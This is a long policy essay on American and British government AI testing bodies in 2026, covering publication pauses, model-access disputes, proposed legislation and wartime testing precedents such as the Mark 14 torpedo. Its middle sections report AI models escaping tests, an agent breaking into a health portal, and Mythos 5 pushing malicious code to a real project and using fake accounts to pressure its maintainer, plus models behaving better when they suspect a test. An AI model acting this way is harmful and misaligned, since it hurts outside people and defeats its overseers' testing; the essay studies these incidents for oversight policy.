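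Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgements of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. They usually answered even when they recognised that the answer might be misused. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Scale, a contractor, made this troubling result about safeguards public while the government's own testers were under orders to hold back.

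NIST was also building a larger supply of tests. According to Defense One (2026), it announced an evaluation platform called AITE in July. Outside groups submit unpublished data with a "meaningful" task, and developers submit models. The first evaluations were due in August.

On 24 November the centre published a draft guide on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. NIST says the centre has also published key practices for handling incidents during model training or testing. That subject became pressing after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer that models had broken out of their tests. Guides like these help other people test AI well, but the public cannot learn from them whether a particular model is dangerous.

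### AI Forge

The centre also takes part in AI Forge, a research programme that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2026. The programme is the clearest evidence that the centre's work is meant to help military users.

Its three research areas are interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which match the work with DARPA that the AI Action Plan had assigned to the centre. The organisers brought together AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges. University teams will do the research using the companies' models and computing power, and the organisers will revisit the challenges every six months. A nonprofit-run forum was due to start managing projects in the summer.

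The programme is meant to make AI more predictable in "high-stakes settings", easier for its operators to understand, and secure when an enemy tries to disrupt it. NSF expects the research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. This makes the programme an enabler by the definition used here.

Some of the research could also reveal reasons to hold back. Researchers working on control seek "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model stays within set limits, and a commander who asked for such evidence and did not get it would have a good reason to wait. But NSF's announcement does not require anyone to ask for it. The announcement also describes the centre as a close collaborator without specifying what it contributes. University research usually takes years, so AI Forge would probably matter little in a war that began soon.

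### Control moves to the White House

The White House had gained a say, formal or informal, over the centre before the publication pause. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with his department, a senior Commerce official told The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays that account. If the official is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

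The centre's leadership was weak throughout this period. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by 8 November. ABC News reported that staff had left and put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

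The centre changed its name again in the autumn because the administration had changed its term for AI. Trump signed an executive order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the administration uses it for the whole field. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date but had its new title by 30 September. The centre was using its new name by 12 October.

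The centre's new name brought no new duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as Lutnick did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The changes in who instructs the centre matter more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The same month he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America's lead in AI.

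On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The names of the three officials were not made public. By 8 November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account suggests the plan was at least partly under way, although the centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

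Critics worried that politics could now influence decisions on matters such as biological weapons, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since ministers and presidents rarely act on the advice of a small office in a standards agency. In a war, testers who report to the White House could quickly warn the president's staff.

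But they would need the same people's permission to repeat that warning to anyone else. The centre had been partly independent because it answered to the commerce secretary rather than the Pentagon. Kratsios and Cairncross don't command troops, but they both work for the president, who is commander-in-chief.

Clayton's appointment adds to this problem. The Director of National Intelligence already helped write the tests for national security AI, and the official who coordinates AI policy now also leads some of the agencies most eager to buy AI. There is no public evidence that Clayton has given the centre orders, and he may end up mostly settling disputes between departments.

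Outsiders have little chance of finding out. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What Congress has proposed

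Congress has never authorised the centre in law, so Lutnick could rename it and the White House could start moving its staff without a vote. A House bill would change that. The 22 June version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present centre's funding. The law would expire after five years.

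Under the bill, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The director would have to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies but would not answer to them. The bill would also guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would let the testers inform the people who decide on war while remaining outside the White House.

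Testing would remain voluntary and could be classified or unclassified. The director could publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", which would make an instruction like the one in June harder to justify but would not rule one out, because the director would still work for the commerce secretary. A company's material could become public only with its consent.

The bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power. It also bars any level of government from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This would probably make companies more open with testers. But on a plain reading, the government could not use such information to justify restrictions like those it put on Anthropic's models in June, so a worrying discovery might have fewer consequences than it does now. The bill has no exemption for defence or emergencies,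 but it hardly needs one because the new centre could not block a military deployment.

Three other proposals would go much further, and none had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards.
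- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Any of these would give a civilian body the power to delay a release, a power the American centre has never had. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, too late for a war in 2027. A power over commercial releases might not cover a model that a developer supplies only to the armed forces. To restrain military use, a law would have to make the regulator's decisions binding on the Pentagon.

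## Britain's institute and its allies in 2026

While the White House was taking control of the American centre, the British government gave its own institute more attention. In November 2026 the prime minister read the institute's warnings to a committee of Parliament and published them the same day. The institute had over a hundred technical experts and about eight times the American centre's funding. But it had no right to see the models it was founded to test, and most of the best models belonged to American companies. American officials twice cut off British access to some of those models that year.

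### How Britain lost access and got it back

The institute tests new models with their developers' permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that getting one would take legislation. In 2023 British officials worried mainly about annoying the developers, but by 2026 they also needed the American government's consent.

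The first interruption came in June, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick's export-control order cut off British testers, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. The second interruption affected foreign testers in particular.

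In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute was not going to get these models for testing either.

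Politico had reported the reason on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had also helped impose the June pause on the American centre's public reports. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

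A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is reasonable when a model can find unknown flaws in software. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier part in Anthropic's tests. Delay also has a drawback for Americans, because a second team can find what the first one misses. In the joint test of 2024, for example, only the British testers had private jailbreaks.

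How much the institute lost depended on the model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations", so British testers could not examine it. Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models were on general sale, so the institute could presumably use them like any other customer, but only after their release. It would also have lacked the versions with safeguards removed, which it needs to find out what a model can do.

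The White House had only made a request, and Anthropic appeared to comply. It had good reason to, because the same government had taken its best models off the market three months earlier. By July, officials were also deciding which companies could have new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's arrangement with Britain was also voluntary. When two governments want incompatible things, a company will probably comply with the one that can shut down its product.

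On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It lasted at least 32 days if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1.

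Newspapers first reported both the request and its reversal, and neither government has published terms that would prevent a repeat. Conner had noted that outsiders could not tell whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In practice, it did so for at least part of September.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew the lesson that the institute should do more work that does not depend on early access:

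- It could develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into an industry standard. Other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including some in the United States.
- It could help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them.
- It could research verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system, and ways to identify and trace AI agents.

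This is a sensible precaution, and Britain is harder to leave out if other governments depend on its software. But ministers would not learn from any of it what the newest American model can do.

RUSI is more concerned with how governments decide who gets access to powerful models. It accepts that there are good reasons to release them in stages, but it objects to a classified threshold that outsiders cannot examine and to companies negotiating alone with a government that can punish them. It argues that a shared, published standard would give companies something to cite when they resist political pressure. Such a standard might have strengthened Anthropic's position in September, though the White House could have ignored it.

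### The July test that reached a real project

In July, after Lutnick had lifted the export controls, the institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, and the model attacked a software project outside the test. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, as usual, but had also left it connected to the internet. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit software. It then made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained the project. The institute says no harm resulted.

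iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* covered the incident in August. In October the institute published its own study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which researchers replayed the scenario many times with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. So the model could apparently recognise the harm, and attacked anyway.

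Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their responses more often described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model classifies the situation as real.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code.

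The institute was fairly candid about the incident. It put its own name on it and published findings that embarrassed both itself and a company whose goodwill it needs. But this is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because the attack took place on a public website and involved a real stranger, so the institute could hardly have kept it quiet. The title of the findings also attributes the failure to the model's "alignment", although the open internet connection was a human mistake. A failure known only to the institute and the developer would be a better test of candour, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether the institute had passed it.

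### The October measures

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, the government announced measures against AI risks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech about them at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July, had given the AI minister a seat in the cabinet.

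The institute has a clear part in only some of the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

| Measure | The institute's part |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the latest frontier models | Does the testing |
| Plan how to respond to serious incidents with AI agents | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Help develop international technical standards for AI | "Significant role" |
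| Use frontier AI to find flaws in government computers | None specified |
| Consider rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses | None specified |
| Support the British AI verification industry | Details to follow |

The testing was a return to normal after an interruption. The government did not mention the interruption and presented the testing as the result of work with developers and the American government. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models tested.

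Planning for agent incidents is the most important new duty. An AI agent carries out long tasks with little supervision, and the government expects a major incident involving agents to spread faster than the emergencies its existing plans cover. In the summer and autumn, several companies' agents broke into outside organisations during tests. One of them, from OpenAI, got into Australia's Medicare portal, and months passed before anyone detected and disclosed it. The institute has relevant experience from July, when it had an incident of its own to manage.

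Ministers planned to add new reporting duties to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of a reporting scheme would depend on how it defined "frontier" and "incident" and on whom it covered. In October the government had not decided any of these. Trump's task force had moved faster, declaring on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

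None of this gave the institute legal power over developers. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks. The speech opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that the earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state had nobody able to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce.

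The government later set aside another £500 million in the autumn Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That total does not show how much will go to the institute.

It is also unclear which department the institute belongs to after Burnham's government reorganised the science department's responsibilities. The institute issued the October announcement jointly with the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but Narayan's speech came out under the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the old science department. In practice it seems to have moved closer to the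 prime minister, and there is no sign that it has moved into defence.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Institute staff had prepared it as a briefing on the growing risks (AI Security Institute (2026)). On 30 November Burnham quoted from the letter before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

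The directors reported that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. If AI did all this without people, the result would be "recursive self-improvement", in which each system builds a more capable successor. The directors said it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go. They believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

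News coverage made the letter sound a little more certain than it was. The Straits Times quoted the institute as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself after he finishes quoting the letter.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the concern in more detail. AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still mostly set the priorities and judge the results. If research speeds up, AI gains dangerous skills such as hacking sooner, and testers have less time to measure them and develop safeguards. The institute added that there are reasons progress could slow down.

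In the passages Burnham read out, the directors did not ask for new powers, and Burnham did not offer any. He set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
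- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami. The third principle would solve the institute's access problem if it became law. For the moment, Burnham was "offering" companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

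Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the companies would agree to any of this, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him that somebody needed to intervene. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

By November 2026 loss of control was the institute's main public warning, and the prime minister was repeating it, although some journalists thought the institute had given up on the issue when it changed its name in 2025. The institute was also speaking more freely than the American centre, but it published the letter because Burnham asked it to. A prime minister who disliked its advice could have kept the letter private.

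### Britain's military AI and who checks it

Burnham was also expanding the armed forces' use of AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, describes two agreements from the government's first months. On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems, meant partly to help the two countries' forces work together. The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

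That second agreement came on the day Anthropic and OpenAI launched the models they were keeping from British testers. Britain was therefore tying its forces more closely to American AI in the month when its own experts were least able to examine it.

The Ministry of Defence made itself responsible for assuring its own AI in its 2024 rulebook, JSP 936. The measures of October and November, which deal with cyber defence, public services and commercial models, did not change that. The institute still works with the ministry's science laboratory on what hostile users might do with AI, but it has no announced role in approving the AI that British forces deploy.

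Cole and Wilkinson call the current approach "Full Integration, No Brakes". They want guardrails that include mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces deploy AI, and they warn that rapid investment without these could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. They accept that AI speeds up decisions and that cheap, precise systems let small armies compete with large ones, but they also point to harm to civilians. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Human rights groups have accused Israel of causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, partly through a targeting system called Lavender, which Israel denies.

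These cases support openness better than they support testing. The Russian drone may have worked as its makers intended, and the accusations about Lavender largely concern what commanders chose to do with its output. A laboratory test would not necessarily have prevented either. Mandatory testing would help more with systems that fail in ways their users do not expect, a common problem with frontier models.

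The argument about dependence on America is stronger. Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable technology British forces rely on. The June export-control order made this fear more credible because it showed that American officials could cut off a model within hours. In the same month Trump had told American agencies to ensure that no vendor could switch off a system their soldiers depend on. Britain could write the same condition into a contract, but it would give little protection if the American government ordered the company to break it.

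RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If the group succeeds, the institute could test that model without Washington's agreement, provided that the companies or a new law allowed it. But competing with the best American models would be very expensive, and the armed forces would probably still want those too.

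The institute's experts know language models and the agents built from them, so it would not be the natural tester for most of what the $6.6 billion buys. They have much less to offer on drone navigation or missile sensors, where the ministry has its own specialists. But nobody in government knows more than the institute about how frontier models fail, which would matter if officers used one to plan operations or analyse intelligence. The simplest reform would be to require the institute's assessment before the forces adopt such a model, and a written response from the ministry.

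### The international network

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was its first chair. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes.

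In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits both "safety" and "security", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The name also reflects that members can most easily agree on how to test a model well.

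Most members did not follow Britain and America towards security. Japan put its institute in a government agency that promotes information technology, South Korea in a public research institute for electronics, Singapore in a university and Canada in its industry department. All four opened as "safety" institutes, and their governments assigned them research, testing and guidance but gave them no power to stop a release.

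The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the model, and bring in independent experts to test it. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. The British institute lacks such legal powers. However, developers are more reluctant to open up to a body that can punish them. The Act's terms are also vague in places, and its code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it.

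The Office is the only member with real power over developers, but it would still have little influence in a war. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office has no power over armies.

The network's members share methods, software and the results of joint tests. Their first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, so participants needed neither a developer's permission nor a security clearance. Much of the cooperation that survived 2026 also required neither. Britain and America published their Kimi K3 assessment in July, between the two interruptions in British access, when Moonshot was about to release the model's weights.

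Sharing gets much harder once the work is classified. Under Trump's June order, the test of a model's hacking ability and the threshold for special handling are both secret. American officials could not give the test questions, and probably not the scores, to a university laboratory in Singapore or a regulator in Brussels unless the recipients had clearances and their governments had an agreement covering the material. Details of unrepaired software flaws would be just as sensitive. Britain, Canada and Australia have a better chance of receiving such material than the others, because they belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States and New Zealand. But Britain's membership did not stop the White House in September from asking American companies to withhold their models.

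## What earlier wars did to government testing and standards bodies

The White House was able to pause the American centre's reports in June 2026 and shut out British testers in September because no law prevented it. A war would put more pressure on both institutes, and neither is old enough to have been through a long one. Four older American agencies did comparable work in or around earlier wars: the National Bureau of Standards, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Atomic Energy Commission. Each had to judge new technology for a government that badly wanted to use it, though none tested anything much like a frontier model.

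### The National Bureau of Standards goes to war

The American centre descends directly from the National Bureau of Standards, which Congress renamed NIST in 1988. The Bureau was part of the Commerce Department, as NIST still is. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, the Bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, sent the department a list of what the Bureau could do in a war. Most of the list was routine standards work, such as testing supplies and certifying instruments. In February 1940 Briggs told military intelligence that the Bureau had "very few projects" for the War Department.

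That June, President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee to distribute weapons research among the country's laboratories, and it eventually gave the Bureau more than twenty projects. According to NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, 90% of the Bureau's staff were doing war research by December 1941, and all of them by February 1943. The staff grew from 950 in 1939 to 2,263 in 1943. Working funds grew from just over $3 million in fiscal year 1940 to $13.5 million in 1944, and most of the increase came from other agencies. Those agencies paid the Bureau a sixth as much as Congress did in 1940, and almost twice as much by 1944.

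Some of this money went into the proximity fuze, a tiny radio transmitter and receiver fitted to a weapon. It sets off the explosive when radio waves reflected from the target show that the weapon is close, so a bomb can burst above soldiers in a trench. The Bureau developed fuzes for bombs, rockets and mortar shells, while another group developed them for anti-aircraft shells. Eight people started the project in December 1940, and more than 400 worked on it in the last two years of the war.

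Factories made almost 2 million fuzes of the Bureau's types, but NIST cites an estimate that American forces used no more than 20,000 of them in Europe and the Pacific. One reason is that commanders held the fuzes back, even from the Normandy landings, because the enemy might recover one and copy it. The testers had no part in that restriction.

The Bureau also helped build the Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself to ships by radar. The Navy used it against Japanese shipping in the last months of the war. The developers of a related bomb, the Pelican, were in such a hurry to get it into production that they accepted minor instrument problems, which seriously flawed the production tests. This is only one project, but it is a bad sign when people at an agency devoted to accurate measurement cut corners on their own product.

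Briggs chaired the government's first uranium committee, which moved cautiously. In July 1941 it recommended just $8,000 for research on plutonium, and the Army took over the atomic bomb project's contracts in 1943. The Bureau's lasting contribution was measurement, which helped make the bomb possible, although the Bureau's chemists designed no part of it. Early reactors needed graphite with very little boron, because boron absorbs the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. The chemists found a reliable way to measure the boron, which allowed manufacturers to remove it. By the end of 1945 the Bureau's laboratories had completed almost 30,000 analyses of bomb materials.

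The Bureau published less as its military work grew. It left confidential research out of its 1941 annual report and soon stopped publishing the reports. A month after Pearl Harbor it withdrew a circular on predicting radio conditions, because the information had become a military secret.

The weapons work continued after the war and grew again during the Korean War. In 1953 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that basic research at the Bureau had been losing ground "at a tragic rate", and recommended moving the weapons programmes to the Defense Department. On 27 September 1953 the Bureau lost four divisions, with almost 1,600 people going to the Army and over 400 to the Navy, as NIST's *The Crucial Decade* recounts. The transfer took more than a third of the Bureau's staff and more than half of its $50 million budget. The Bureau returned to its normal work thirteen years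 after the first fuze experiments.

The Bureau did military work even though it belonged to a civilian department throughout. Being in the Commerce Department may therefore protect the American centre from military work less than it seems to. The centre is also small enough that a modest amount of defence money could change what it does.

But the armed forces of 1940 were short of scientists and needed the Bureau's physicists and workshops. Today the Pentagon has many laboratories, Britain has Dstl, and private companies build the frontier models, so nobody would ask either institute to build a rival to Claude or GPT. In a war, officials would more likely ask for something like the boron work, measuring what a model does badly so that others can fix it. The centre's part in AI Forge, the research programme it shares with DARPA, is already close to this.

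### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest American submarine torpedo when the United States entered World War II. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and the Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had designed, built and tested it. The torpedo had three serious faults, each of which hid the next. It ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

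The magnetic exploder was supposed to detonate the torpedo under a ship's hull, where there was no armour. In May 1926 Newport tried it in two live shots at an old submarine. One torpedo sank the submarine and the other passed underneath without exploding, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. The Navy made no other destructive test of the exploder before the war, according to the chapter *Torpedoes* in the Bureau's official history. Money was one reason, since a torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter plane without its engine.

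Many cheaper tests missed the depth fault. In practice shots, the Navy replaced the warhead with a lighter head that would float, and set the torpedo to pass under the target to avoid damaging either. The torpedo's depth sensor was also in a place where the flow of water lowered the pressure, so the torpedo reacted as if it were too shallow and went deeper. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that had almost exactly the same error, so the readings looked right. AI testers can make a similar mistake when they use one model to grade another, because both may have learned the same errors.

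There were warnings before the war. In 1938 half the torpedoes failed in one destroyer exercise, and many came up covered in mud from 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator mostly blamed poor maintenance. In 1939 a visiting physicist reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the magnetic exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. The exploder's existence was kept secret from the fleet until 1941, so submariners could not find its faults either.

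When submarine captains began to report failures, the Bureau first blamed the captains, according to Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*. The Navy removed some of them from command for supposed incompetence. Submariners had to prove each fault themselves:

| Fault | How submariners proved it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran too deep | Fired torpedoes through nets in Australia, June 1942 | Bureau criticised the method, then confirmed a 10-foot error in August |
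| Magnetic exploder | Patrol reports and decoded Japanese messages | Admiral Nimitz ordered his Pacific Fleet to disable it, mid-1943 |
| Contact exploder | Fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads onto steel plates, mid-1943 | Lighter firing pins, by about September 1943 |

By the time of the net tests, submarines in the Pacific had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. The Bureau reinvestigated only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. Milford recounts in a history for the Naval Submarine League that Newport's own tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands until the following spring. The contact exploder also failed. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded.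 The repairs took about 21 months from Pearl Harbor, and Cox dates the Mark 14's reliability to early 1944.

The Bureau had some excuse. In mid-1943 a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. The figure was wrong, but it came from the submariners' side. Some captains also reported hits with over 60% of their torpedoes while others, with the same equipment, reported under 10%, which suggested human error. The Submarine Review also defends the Bureau by pointing to the much better exploders it had developed by the end of the war. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study from Montana State University, argues that the Navy command's denial was inevitable.

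"Inevitable" seems too strong. While the submariners were testing the contact exploder against their cliff, the Bureau ran its own tests against armour plate, and it quickly endorsed the submariners' solution. Its chief, Admiral William Blandy, had already ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. So people in the same organisation could respond well once its leaders wanted to know the truth.

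The closest AI parallels to the torpedo case are bodies that check what they use themselves. Britain's Ministry of Defence vouches for its own AI, and the NSA uses frontier models while helping to write the tests for them. The American centre and the British institute neither build nor buy these weapons, so the torpedo case supports consulting them more than it predicts how they would behave. It also complicates the idea that testing that slows deployment must annoy the people fighting. The submariners wanted harder tests because they were the ones who died if a weapon failed.

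Cost is a much weaker excuse for not testing AI, since testers can run a model thousands of times for less than the price of a torpedo. But realistic conditions are still hard to arrange, as the British institute found when it replayed its July incident.

### An independent tester and the rush to armour vehicles

In the early 1980s the armed services tested the weapons they wanted to buy, and members of both parties in Congress suspected that the tests were too easy. In September 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In operational tests, ordinary troops try a weapon in combat-like conditions. The services still run the tests, but the Director approves the plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the Director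 must report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

The Director must report but has no veto, though a report can be enough to end a program. In 1985 the first Director found that the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did not protect troops adequately, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

Roadside bombs caused about 75% of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In February 2007 the Pentagon began a programme to replace lightly protected Humvees with mine-resistant vehicles, or MRAPs, and that May the defense secretary declared it the department's most important purchase. By October 2009 Congress had provided about $22.7 billion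 for more than 16,000 vehicles, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009).

The Pentagon built, tested and delivered the vehicles at the same time. It promised to buy at least four vehicles from each of nine suppliers, and GAO found that later orders depended partly on test results. So a company could lose business over a poor vehicle without holding up the programme. DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* and the office's later reports show what happened to the testing:

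| Step | Kept, shortened or late? |
|---|---|
| Test plan | Kept; DOT&E approved it in 2007 |
| Developmental, live-fire and operational tests of the first six vehicles | Kept, but alongside deliveries; finished in fiscal year 2008 |
| Driving tests of a later all-terrain model | Shortened to 2,000 miles before delivery, with 24,000 more planned |
| Operational test of the all-terrain model | Late; planned for December 2009, after first deliveries in October |
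| Full assessment for Congress | Late; delivered in March 2010 |

In live-fire tests, testers attack a vehicle with real weapons to see whether the crew would survive. DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)* warned that testing before delivery would provide only "limited information" on the vehicle's safety, survivability and reliability.

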